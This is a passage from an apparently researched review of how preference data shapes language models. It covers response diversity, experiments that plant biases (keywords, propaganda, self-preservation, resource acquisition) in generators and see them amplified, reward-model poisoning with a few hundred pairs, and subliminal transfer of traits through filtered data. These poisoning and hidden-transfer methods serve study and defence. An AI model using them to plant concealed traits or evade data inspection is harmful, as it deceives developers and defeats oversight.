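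With this instruction, which mentions neither value, the share of sets containing a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. A 15% chance of at least one traditional answer among four separately sampled responses corresponds to about 4% per response, and at that rate it would take 23 separate responses to reach 60%. The true number is probably higher, since some prompts hardly ever produce a traditional answer.

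### The test on PRISM

Better coverage is useful only if a model can learn more from it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues used PRISM, which they call the most diverse open preference dataset before theirs. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from many countries, including samples that match the British and American censuses. The crowdworkers talked to models about values and controversial subjects and rated the responses without guidelines on what makes a response good. The candidate responses in the opening turn of each conversation came from a pool of 21 models, so PRISM already had varied labellers, suitable subjects and many generators.

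The researchers kept PRISM's opening prompts and compared three sets of candidate responses, which were PRISM's original responses, separate samples from Llama 3.3 70B, and negatively correlated samples from the same model. They replaced the human labels with those of a GPT-4o judge that always favoured one chosen value. The same judge then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The test therefore measures whether a model can learn the judge's preference from a given set of candidates, even if the judge sometimes misidentifies the value.

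They tried four methods: prompting with ten examples of chosen responses, supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, DPO, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to a prompt and training makes the ones that score above the group's average more likely. The table gives win rates for Llama 3.1 8B on the two values that models seldom express, where 50% means no change.

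| Value | Method | One model, sampled separately | PRISM's 21 models | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Prompting | 49.0% | 51.1% | 52.5% |
| Traditional | Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 56.3% | 69.6% |
| Traditional | DPO | 48.9% | 56.3% | 81.2% |
| Traditional | GRPO | 51.2% | 58.3% | 82.7% |
| Survival | Prompting | 40.1% | 49.4% | 42.8% |
| Survival | Fine-tuning | 46.9% | 61.4% | 73.9% |
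| Survival | DPO | 50.9% | 61.6% | 80.8% |
| Survival | GRPO | 49.2% | 65.0% | 79.6% |

Using 21 generators helped somewhat, but one model with the new instruction did much better than they did under fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO. With prompting, it was barely ahead of the 21 models for traditional values and behind them for survival values. The instruction also helped with values that models already favour. For self-expression, DPO reached 67.6% with separate samples from one model, 63.2% with PRISM's responses and 95.8% with negatively correlated samples. When every candidate expresses the same value, a choice between them carries no information about that value.

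The DPO comparison is cleaner than the GRPO one because the DPO runs used the same KL penalty for all three datasets. In GRPO, some models trained for traditional or survival values on the separately sampled responses collapsed into refusals or answered "no" to almost everything. The researchers prevented this with a stronger penalty, which also keeps a model closer to its starting behaviour. For survival values with the 8B model, the penalty was four times as strong for the separately sampled datasets as for the negatively correlated one.

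When asked whether organic food is healthier than genetically modified food, several models trained on the new samples opened with phrases such as "From an economic perspective". These openings probably came from the candidate responses, because Zhang and colleagues later added an instruction to avoid them. They could also make a value easier for the judge to detect, so some of the highest win rates may partly reflect these phrases.

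### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues then used negatively correlated sampling to build a dataset, Community Alignment. It contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In the first turn, annotators chose among four responses, three negatively correlated and one ordinary. In later turns, all four were negatively correlated. The researchers told annotators to follow their own opinions and values, whereas NVIDIA's labellers for HelpSteer3-Preference followed detailed guidelines.

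At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where people disagree. Annotators also explained 44% of their choices. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers have more data for fitting a model to one person's tastes.

The annotators were less representative than the people in the survey. In India, 69% of them were men. People over 55 often needed help by video call to use the software, and everyone had to know some English because the instructions were in English. The researchers selected a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity, but they couldn't also balance it by education.

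A more basic limitation is that Llama 3.3 70B wrote every candidate response. The dataset contains only the values Llama expresses when asked for diversity, and a religious user may find its idea of a traditional answer unconvincing. The labels also can't capture preferences about a habit that all four responses share, such as a cheerful tone. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they showed improvement on only two dimensions of value, though the sampled responses often differ in other ways too.

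In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) start from values instead of responses. They take people's answers to an international values survey and have language models write a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected response to match each person's views. Their first release has about 500,000 such triplets for 20 countries. The generated text loses some of the information in the survey answers. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a person came from 89.4% of the time using the survey answers and 78.0% using the generated text, compared with 20% by chance.

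In tests on five countries, a model trained on PLURAL matched each country's profile in a separate study of cultural values more closely than one trained on Community Alignment. GPT-5 Mini both helped write PLURAL and judged this test, which creates a risk of preference leakage, but evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also found the PLURAL-trained models more typical of their countries. The approach assumes that survey answers predict what people want from a chatbot. Zhang and colleagues found that the five countries hardly differed on everyday prompts, which is a reason to doubt that assumption for ordinary requests.

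### Other measurements of sameness

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also compared models' texts directly in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models the same 100 open-ended requests from WildChat and collected 50 responses per request from each model. They measured similarity, which has a maximum of 1, with an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between one model's responses to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

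They also collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses. Reward models' scores tracked the average human rating less well when responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Making the candidate responses more varied may therefore not be enough if the reward model scores equally good answers differently.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that the similarity figures need a better comparison. Responses to unrelated prompts have a similarity of about 0.11, but any two sensible answers to the same prompt will score much higher. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% exceeded 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded 0.8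 two to three times as often, so some sameness remains after this correction.

Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the responses used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with crowdworkers but set it aside because they suspected chatbots had written most of the answers.

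Zhang and colleagues' coverage figures have the same gap, because they didn't measure how often four answers written by people would include a traditional one. The gap matters less for preference data than for claims about human creativity, since a labeller can't choose an answer that isn't among the options, whatever people would have written.

Most studies that include human writing find that models are more uniform than people. In *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026), six models' comments on student essays were 27–50% more similar to one another than comments by teachers and other people were, and removing superficial variation widened the gap to 48–59%. Commands appeared in 47% of the human comments and 73% of the models'. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites a study by Wenger and Kenett that found a similar result on standard creativity tests. In *Expressing Social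 Emotions* (2026), which compares ratings of emotions across cultures, the average correlation was 0.72 between two models and 0.47 between models and people.

There are exceptions. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one high-temperature setting of Gemini 2.5 used words more evenly than people did in a word-association task, though people came first in sentence completion. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites work by Shypula and colleagues showing that overall variety can fall without reducing variety among the good responses, which matters because a labeller gains little from a fourth option that is different but useless.

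The choice of comparison can even reverse a result. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) studied models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Models seem to agree more than their accuracy alone would predict, but much of this excess disappears after accounting for question difficulty, and for some pairs of models it becomes slightly negative. The correction can also hide real sameness, because a mistake that all the models share makes a question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement couldn't be distinguished from noise, but it emerged as they added models from other companies. Their experiments concern right and wrong answers, so they don't directly challenge the findings about values.

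Schaeffer and colleagues' work also supports the idea behind negatively correlated sampling, that prompting can bring out answers a model seldom gives by default. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses they could classify under their most effective rewordings of the prompt, such as asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and they didn't test whether the responses were as good as those to the original prompt.

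## Experiments that plant a visible bias in the generator

When a policy picks up a habit, researchers usually can't tell whether it came from the generator, the labellers or the model the policy was trained from. An experimenter who plants the habit knows its source and can count how often it appears at each later step. Hahm and colleagues planted the word "AI" by fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to produce two kinds of answer: helpful, safe ones that kept mentioning AI, and unhelpful, harmful ones that didn't. Asked about cold dough, for example, such a generator would either explain it correctly and add a needless remark about AI, or give bad baking advice without mentioning AI.

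The resulting process has been called alignment tampering, because the model in training shapes the preference data it will be trained on. The process doesn't require the model to know that it is being trained, although the name suggests intent.

### Choosing among several answers

Hahm and colleagues built two versions of the generator. One produced the mixture mainly when a prompt contained an ordinary phrase that served as a trigger. The other had no trigger and used the keyword in about half of its responses to any prompt. The second version is closer to an ordinary generator, whose biases don't depend on a trigger.

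GPT-4.1 ranked the generator's responses by quality. The researchers trained a reward model on those rankings and used it for best-of-N sampling. The ceiling in the table is the theoretical upper bound, $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the observed starting rate of 45.4%.

| Candidates (N) | Selected responses with the keyword | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.4% | 45.4% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 70.2% |
| 4 | 81.6% | 91.1% |
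| 8 | 93.6% | 99.2% |
| 16 | 97.2% | Over 99.9% |

The results stay slightly below the ceiling, partly because a response without the keyword sometimes scores higher, presumably when it is the better answer. With two candidates, both contain the keyword about 21% of the time, and exactly one does about 50% of the time. To reach 65.0%, the reward model must have picked the keyword response in roughly nine out of ten of those mixed pairs.

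*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* gives an exact formula for any number of candidates:

$$\text{change}=N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\,U^{N-1}\big)$$

Here $g$ is 1 if a response contains the keyword and 0 if not, $U$ is the share of the generator's responses to the same prompt that score no higher, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two tend to rise together. With 16 candidates, a response that outscores 90% of the others has a weight of $0.9^{15}\approx0.21$, while one in the middle has a weight of about 0.00003. The result therefore depends almost entirely on how common the keyword is among the highest-scoring responses.

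The ceiling also assumes that the generator is equally likely to use the keyword for every prompt. If it rarely does for some prompts, even 16 candidates may not include one with the keyword. The published figures don't show how much of the gap comes from such prompts and how much from responses without the keyword that outscored the rest.

The gap was larger in the version with a trigger, where the rate rose from 20% to 60% against a ceiling of 97%. This is partly because the generator used the keyword unevenly, in 42.4% of responses to prompts containing the trigger and 11.8% of the others. About a fifth of the prompts in HH-RLHF, the source of the test prompts, contain the trigger, and allowing for this lowers the ceiling to about 89%. With a similar generator built on Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose from 24.4% to 78.2%, so the effect is not limited to Qwen.

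### How judgments of quality favour a keyword

The researchers examined the labels most closely in the version with a trigger. They took 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF and generated four responses to each. GPT-4.1 ranked them on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness. The top-ranked response became the chosen one and the bottom-ranked response became the rejected one.

To check that the result didn't depend on an AI judge, they also hired 20 people through the crowdworking site Prolific. Each person picked the best and worst of four responses for 50 prompts, which gave 993 usable comparisons.

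| Where the keyword appeared | GPT-4.1's labels | People's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the chosen response | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only in the rejected response | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| In both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| In neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

When two responses had similar content and only one kept mentioning the keyword, AI, GPT-4.1 chose the one that didn't 79.4% of the time. Its labels still favoured the keyword because the generator's better answers contained it.

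People often disagreed with GPT-4.1 about individual responses. Their choice of the best response matched its top-ranked one 54% of the time, and their choice of the worst matched its bottom-ranked one 42% of the time, compared with 25% for random picking. Even so, the keyword imbalance was almost as strong in their labels as in GPT-4.1's.

Labelling more than doubled the keyword's frequency before any reward model was trained. The generator used the keyword in about 20% of its responses, but 44% of the responses GPT-4.1 chose as the best of four contained it.

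### What the reward model learned

To measure how the reward model scored the keyword itself, Hahm and colleagues had another model write pairs of responses to 1,000 new prompts. The two responses in each pair were similar except that one kept mentioning AI. The reward model scored that response higher in 76.9% of pairs, and the implicit reward in the DPO-trained policy did so in 74.4%.

In these matched pairs, the average score was 5.84 with the keyword and 5.23 without it, a difference of 0.61. The gap was far larger for the generator's own responses during best-of-N sampling, which averaged 6.57 with the keyword and −1.91 without it. The comparison is rough because the two sets of responses came from different models, but it suggests that the keyword itself accounts for well under a tenth of the larger gap and that most of the reward was for quality.

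Both PPO and DPO raised the keyword's rate from 19.4% to nearly 100%. During the same training, GPT-4.1 judged the responses better than the starting model's more and more often, so a developer who tracked only that win rate would have seen steady improvement without noticing the keyword.

The PPO runs used a very weak KL penalty ($\beta = 0.001$). A stronger penalty might have kept the keyword's frequency below 100%, but it would probably have reduced quality somewhat, since nearly all of the policy's good answers initially contained the keyword.

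### Nine other biases

The keyword is harmless, so the team repeated the best-of-N experiment with nine biases that could matter more. Three were propaganda (sexism, populism and militarism), and three promoted Tesla, Coca-Cola or Nike. The other three resembled goals that an AI system might pursue as a means to almost any end: preserving itself, acquiring resources and improving its own reasoning.

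All nine biases became more common as the number of candidates grew. In 32–43% of the preference pairs, only the chosen response showed the bias, while in at most 1.5% only the rejected one did. For Tesla, only the rejected response showed it in 0.02% of pairs, about one pair in the whole dataset.

Responses containing sexist claims could win on quality, even though the judge's instructions asked for harmless answers, because the generator's other answers were often worse, telling users to do dangerous things. A judge who has to pick one of four responses can't reject them all. These results show how much a poor set of candidates can influence a judge's choice, but they aren't evidence that labellers are indifferent to sexism.

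The keyword also spread when the team took prompts from three other preference datasets. The chosen response contained the keyword and the rejected one did not in about 30% of pairs built from HelpSteer or UltraFeedback prompts, and in 38% of those from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Hahm and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, which occurs naturally in all three datasets. But only 4% of UltraFeedback's prompts contain the trigger, so most of the effect there must come from prompts without it.

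### Separating the keyword from quality

If the link between keyword and quality drives the effect, weakening the link should weaken the effect. The researchers tested this with two more generators. Responses with the keyword were only slightly better than those without it for one generator, and about equally good for the other.

With the slight advantage, the keyword's rate rose from 11.0% to 33.2% as the number of candidates increased from one to 16. It didn't rise without the advantage.

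The paper calls the first case "weak correlation", which is a little misleading, because labellers chose the keyword responses very consistently even though they were only slightly better. The keyword appeared only in the chosen response in 22.56% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 0.66%, a ratio of 34 to one. A preference label doesn't show how much better the chosen response was, so a small advantage can have a large effect if it is reliable.

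In the case with no advantage, the keyword appeared only in the chosen response in 5.74% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 9.21%. The labels were therefore slightly biased against the keyword, which fits GPT-4.1's tendency to rate down needless mentions of AI.

### Reward models that never saw the biased data

Using a reward model trained elsewhere may not avoid the problem. Hahm and colleagues tested four public ones, Skywork-Reward, SARM, URM and QRM. In matched pairs, all four usually gave the response with the keyword a lower score. But when they scored the generator's own responses, those with the keyword scored much higher than those without it.

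| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the keyword response scored higher | Average score of the generator's keyword responses | Average score of its other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the biased data | 76.9% | 6.57 | −1.91 |
| Skywork-Reward | 24.2% | −6.34 | −37.4 |
| SARM | 13.8% | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| URM | 12.9% | 6.43 | −0.11 |
| QRM | 30.3% | 2.44 | 1.42 |

(Each reward model has its own scale, so only the differences within a row matter.)

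The keyword became more common under best-of-N sampling with all four. A reward model that mildly penalizes the keyword will still select an answer containing it if all the good candidates do. A better reward model can therefore at most partly fix such a habit in a generator, because the candidates also need to include good answers without it.

### Biased data and an ordinary policy

Another control did the reverse, pairing biased preference data with a policy whose response quality had no link to the keyword. The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.2 3B, on ordinary chat data. To check that these models had no such link, they used SARM to select among the models' responses. The keyword became slightly less common in the selected responses as the number of candidates grew from four to 16.

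The researchers then trained reward models on the biased preference data and used these reward models to train the clean models with PPO. At each policy's peak win rate, the keyword's rate had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama.

These increases are evidence that a habit can pass from one model's responses into another model through a reward model, but they are far smaller than the rise to nearly 100% in the original generator. In the clean models, the keyword could spread only through the reward model's direct preference for it, which was small compared with its preference for quality. Chance could also explain much of Llama's four-point rise if the test used 500 prompts, as in the main experiment.

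In the last control, the team mixed biased pairs, in which only the chosen response contained the keyword, into the original HH-RLHF dataset at shares of 0%, 3% and 5%. At 5%, best-of-N sampling amplified the keyword about as much as it had with the fully biased dataset. The other 95% of the pairs probably did little to counter the bias, because few of them would have included a rejected response that mentioned AI.

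### Attempted remedies and their cost

Hahm and colleagues first tried repeating the whole process. In each new round, they used the best policy so far to generate responses to 2,560 new prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank the responses. They added the new pairs to the old ones, trained a new reward model, and trained the original generator again from the start.

The second and third rounds made little difference. The keyword spread more slowly in the fourth round and much more slowly in the fifth, but quality also improved more slowly.

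The make-up of the data explains why. By the fifth round, both responses contained the keyword in 64.5% of pairs, up from 3.1%. Such pairs do not train the reward model to favour the keyword, but they only diluted the pairs that do. The share of pairs with the keyword only in the chosen response fell from 41.2% to 16.9%, while their number grew from about 2,100 to about 2,600. The number with the keyword only in the rejected response stayed at about six out of more than 15,000. The reward model still had almost no examples in which a good response without the keyword was preferred to one with it, because the generator produced so few good responses without it. The ties that Moya and colleagues propose would have to come from another source, such as an editor who removes the keyword from good responses.

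The team also tried three kinds of reward model designed to resist irrelevant features:

- InfoRM limits how much information about a response the reward model can retain, keeping only what helps predict the label.
- WARM averages the parameters of several reward models trained with different settings.
- RRM adds pairs that use responses written for other prompts, to balance irrelevant features between chosen and rejected responses.

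| Reward model | Matched pairs in which the keyword response scored higher | Highest keyword rate under PPO | Highest win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% | 64% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% | Over 90% |
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% | 70% |

InfoRM and RRM limited the keyword's spread, but the policy's win rate also stayed low (50% would mean no improvement). WARM allowed a large gain in quality, but the keyword appeared in every response. Under best-of-N sampling, the keyword spread with all three methods much as it did with the standard reward model.

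InfoRM has trouble with this kind of bias because it discards information that doesn't help predict the label, and the keyword does help. WARM averages several models, which can cancel their individual errors, but its models all learned from the same biased pairs. RRM comes closest to addressing the cause because it changes the data. After its additions, the keyword appeared only in the chosen response in 10.3% of pairs and only in the rejected one in 4.1%, which is far more balanced than before but still uneven. On their project page, Hahm and colleagues suggest that prevention probably requires separating quality from the unwanted behaviour when generating responses, labelling them or optimizing the policy.

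### A detector with many false alarms

The same team also proposed a way to detect the problem. If a generator gives two distinct kinds of answer, its responses should form two clusters, one with high rewards and one with low rewards. To look for these clusters, the researchers sampled 512 responses to each of 200 prompts, extracted a language model's internal representation of each response, and tested whether the representations fell into separate groups.

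The test flagged 50 prompts for the generator with a trigger and only two for an ordinary model, so it is a promising way to detect that something is wrong with a generator.

The test was much worse at identifying which prompts contained the trigger. Hahm and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 56%, but this appears to be the share of flagged prompts that were wrong, since they also report a precision of 0.44. On that reading, about 28 of the 50 flags were false alarms, and the usual false-positive rate, the share of trigger-free prompts that were flagged, would be about 17%. The test also missed 44% of the prompts that contained the trigger.

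The researchers note that the trigger was the most common two-word phrase in the flagged prompts, which might help a developer find it. But it appeared 28 times, while "of the" appeared 27 times, so a developer who didn't already know the trigger would have had little reason to pick it out. The method also depends on the responses being of sharply different kinds, so an ordinary generator that includes slightly more compliments in its better answers might not produce two clusters.

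### Format bias from a few hundred pairs

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a bias in the preference data rather than in the generator. They chose bold text and lists because these are easy to add, remove and count.

The researchers started with UltraFeedback and deleted every pair that contained the format they were studying. They then added a small number of pairs whose responses were identical except for the format, with the formatted one marked as chosen. They trained a reward model on each mixture and tested it on 200 new pairs that differed only in format. A score of 50% would mean no preference.

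| Share of added pairs | Bold version scored higher | List version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

A share of 0.7% is only a few hundred pairs, and two features of the design help explain why so few were enough. The added pairs differed only in format, so the reward model could fit them only by rewarding format. The researchers had also removed all other formatted examples, so the remaining 99% of the data contained no pairs in which a formatted response lost. Ordinary data would include some badly written lists that lost to good paragraphs, and the same number of biased pairs would probably have less effect there.

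Deleting the examples didn't make the reward model neutral either. With no added pairs, it still slightly favoured bold text, and when the researchers used it to label data for DPO, the policy produced more bold text and lists than before. A likely reason is that the model they built it from, Llama 3 8B, already used a lot of both.

### From formatted rewards to formatted answers

Zhang and colleagues next used the reward model with both biases, whose training data included 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, to train a policy that had rarely used bold text. They compared ordinary DPO, which labels one large batch of responses, with methods that keep generating new responses during training. The table also includes two models that other teams trained from the same starting point, using reward models with no planted bias. The win rates are from AlpacaEval 2, judged by GPT-4 and adjusted for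 length.

| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO, one batch | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| DPO in rounds, another team | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| PPO, another team | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

Repeated rounds of DPO amplified the formats more than a single batch did with the same total number of prompts. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy can raise its reward more easily by changing its format than by improving its content, and that generating new responses throughout training gives it more chances to raise its reward through format.

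The two comparison models had no planted bias, yet one used bold text more than any of the deliberately biased policies did, and the other used more lists. The experiment shows that a small bias in the data can reach the policy, but it doesn't show that the planted pairs caused all of the increase in the biased policies. Ordinary preference data may have caused much of that increase.

The win rates may also overstate the gain in quality. In a separate test, GPT-4 judged pairs that differed only in bold text, and the bold version won 89.5% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. A policy that learned only to use more bold text would probably have improved its score.

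### When the unwanted feature can be counted

Zhang and colleagues had more success with remedies than Hahm and colleagues. They started with a reward model trained on unfiltered UltraFeedback data, which favoured bold text in 89.0% of matched pairs and lists in 92.5%. Deleting every pair that contained either format lowered these rates to 49.0% and 52.5%, but removed 57% of the data. Accuracy on the harder chat questions in RewardBench fell from 71.4% to 64.4%, and safety accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.5%.

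Their other method kept the data and split the reward into two scores. During training, one score had to be unrelated to the amount of bold text or the number of list items, while the other captured the effect of format. The developer then discards the format score. An early version worked poorly for bold text because most training batches contained too little of it to measure a correlation. After the researchers grouped the formatted examples, the reward model favoured bold text in 50.5% of matched pairs and lists in 53.0%. Its accuracy was 72.8% on the harder chat questions and 82.9% on safety, about the same as before.

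This method works when the developer knows which feature to count. A program can easily find bold text, but flattery and subtle political propaganda are harder to detect. The data must also include good responses without the feature. UltraFeedback has plenty of good responses without lists, but Hahm and colleagues' generator wrote hardly any without the keyword.

### Does this happen in ordinary training?

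The main limit of the keyword experiments is that the researchers built the correlation themselves. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether it arises naturally in standard training. Their generator was also an extreme case, because its plain answers were often dangerous as well as unhelpful. An ordinary model's responses also vary in quality, but rarely that much.

Ordinary data contain milder versions of the pattern. Zhang and colleagues counted formats in about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people voted on responses from many models. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the preferred responses and 31.7% of the others, and bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%, respectively. These figures don't show whether voters liked the formatting or better models used more of it. Either way, a reward model trained on the votes could learn to reward the format.

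The correlation can be much stronger when one model writes all the chosen responses and another writes all the rejected ones, as in the delta-learning recipe behind Olmo 3. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* proves that a single feature then predicts the winner with accuracy

$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

where $p_c$ and $p_r$ are the rates at which the two models use the feature. If the stronger model pays compliments in 60% of its responses and the weaker one in 20%, compliments alone identify the chosen response 70% of the time.

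The paper found that responses from Qwen3-4B were longer than those from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B in 82% of pairs. In answers to mathematics questions, a simple classifier that used only formatting, not length or content, separated the chosen from the rejected responses with a score of 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is chance. These differences came from using two generators with fixed roles, not from a bias that anyone had planted.

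Policies trained on such data learned to tell chosen from rejected responses unusually well, but their benchmark scores barely improved. A small Olmo 2 model gained 4.8 points on average when trained on data from many generators and a judge, but lost about 0.1 points on average when trained on data from single pairs of generators. This fits the idea that the policies were learning style instead of quality. But the researchers didn't count how often the features appeared in the trained policies' own responses, so the study shows the correlation but doesn't directly show amplification. The many-generator dataset also used a judge, which could explain part of its advantage.

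In one commercial case, a model's verbal habit was amplified, but the cause was not cleanly tested. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, in which a reward signal for good answers accidentally favoured metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so it was nearly 80 times as likely as the other modes to mention one. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to the other modes.

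In the goblin case, the reward signal itself favoured mentions of the creatures, whereas in the keyword experiment Hahm and colleagues' labellers judged only quality. The case is therefore good evidence that a verbal habit can grow and spread in ordinary training, but not that it can do so merely by accompanying better answers. *Where the goblins came from* reports that OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never had the Nerdy personality.

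## Experiments on traits passed without visible content

Developers can detect some generator biases, such as overuse of the word "AI", by counting words. But some traits pass between models through text that seems to contain no sign of them, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and named subliminal learning. If this also occurs in preference data, developers can't find out what a dataset will teach just by reading the responses.

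### A liking for owls in lists of numbers

Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the standard experiment in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Researchers use a system prompt, an instruction that applies to every request, to tell a model that it loves owls. They ask the model to continue short lists of numbers, and they discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a student, a second copy of the original model, on these lists without the system prompt. When asked to name its favourite animal, the student often says owls.

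*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. Feng and colleagues disagree. With 25,800 lists from a model told to love cats, a student trained with the smallest LoRA setting named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student trained by updating all its parameters. But with 500,000 lists, updating all the parameters also passed on the preference strongly.

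Removing explicit mentions doesn't stop the effect because the lists never contained any. The system prompt slightly changes the probability of each number the model might write. If $P_s$ gives the model's probabilities with the system prompt and $P_0$ gives them without it, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_s}\big[\log P_s(y\mid x)-\log P_0(y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}(P_s\,\|\,P_0)\ \ge 0$$

On average, the lists fit the owl-loving version of the model better than the plain one. The student starts as the plain version, and training moves it towards whatever fits the lists better. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) measured this difference in fit for four animals. The model's average loss on new lists was 0.410 with the original animal prompt and 0.516 with its default prompt.

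Ordinary sentences can also carry a trait, though the text sometimes contains faint clues. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a model told to favour Catholicism answered everyday requests, and a judge given the target preference removed any answer that seemed to hint at it. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one answer in 200. When they generated new answers and filtered them with a different judge, a student still named Catholicism, but about half as often.

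Rewriting the text may not remove the trait either. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) cites work by Gisler, He and Qiu in which a bias survived faithful paraphrasing and even passed through text that contradicted it. But the effect is uneven. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), text summaries passed on a liking for whales almost every time but never a liking for giraffes.

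### Choosing pairs from ordinary preference data

In these experiments, a biased model wrote the text. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) showed in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that new text isn't necessary. They selected subsets of existing preference data that seemed unrelated to a trait, and models trained on them acquired the trait.

Their explanation starts from the observation that an instruction such as "bring up elephants in everything" changes the probability of nearly every response a model could give, including responses about household budgets. They propose that these changes follow a simple pattern:

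$$\log P(y\mid x,s)\approx \phi(s)\cdot\psi(x,y)$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt, $x$ is the context and $y$ is the response. $\phi(s)$ and $\psi(x,y)$ are lists of roughly 10,000 numbers, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Each list can be treated as a direction in space. An instruction moves the model in one direction, and training on a preference pair moves it in another, determined by the difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Most pairs move the model very slightly towards or away from elephants, even if neither response has anything to do with animals.

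Suppose each of 10,000 pairs pushes the model one unit towards or away from elephants. If the directions are random, the pushes mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 100 units in either direction. If someone selects pairs so that 55% push towards elephants, the total is 1,000 units in that direction. Syla and Li (2026) point out in their lecture notes on this work, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, that each pair may look harmless when read alone because the effect comes from the sum.

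*Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them* (Shetty, 2026) describes experiments with Tülu 2.5, a general preference dataset from Ivison and colleagues' project. The team removed every example that mentioned the target animal, but models trained on the filtered data still brought it up in answers to unrelated questions. One answer about budgeting compared large unexpected bills to an elephant in the bushes. Training on other subsets made models reply in a language that didn't appear in the training data or adopt the persona of a despotic ruler.

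The method also works on text that people wrote. Feng and colleagues selected pairs from SHP and from Stack Exchange to promote owls. The model put owls in 0.5% of its stories before training, and did so more often after training on either selection.

The preference for owls came from how the SHP pairs were selected, not from the Reddit users who wrote the responses. Using human-written responses therefore doesn't protect a dataset if a model helps decide which pairs to keep. Developers already use models to filter data, as Djuhera and colleagues did with a reward model when they built UltraMix. But in the owl experiments, researchers selected for the trait on purpose, so the results don't show that a filter for quality would favour a hidden trait by accident.

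The KL penalty should limit what a policy learns, but it was not a dependable safeguard. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled its weight, $\beta$, in DPO, the owl preference became stronger. Quadrupling it again reversed some or all of that increase. They suggest that a penalty favours simple changes to the model, and a preference for one animal may be one.

### When only the labels are biased

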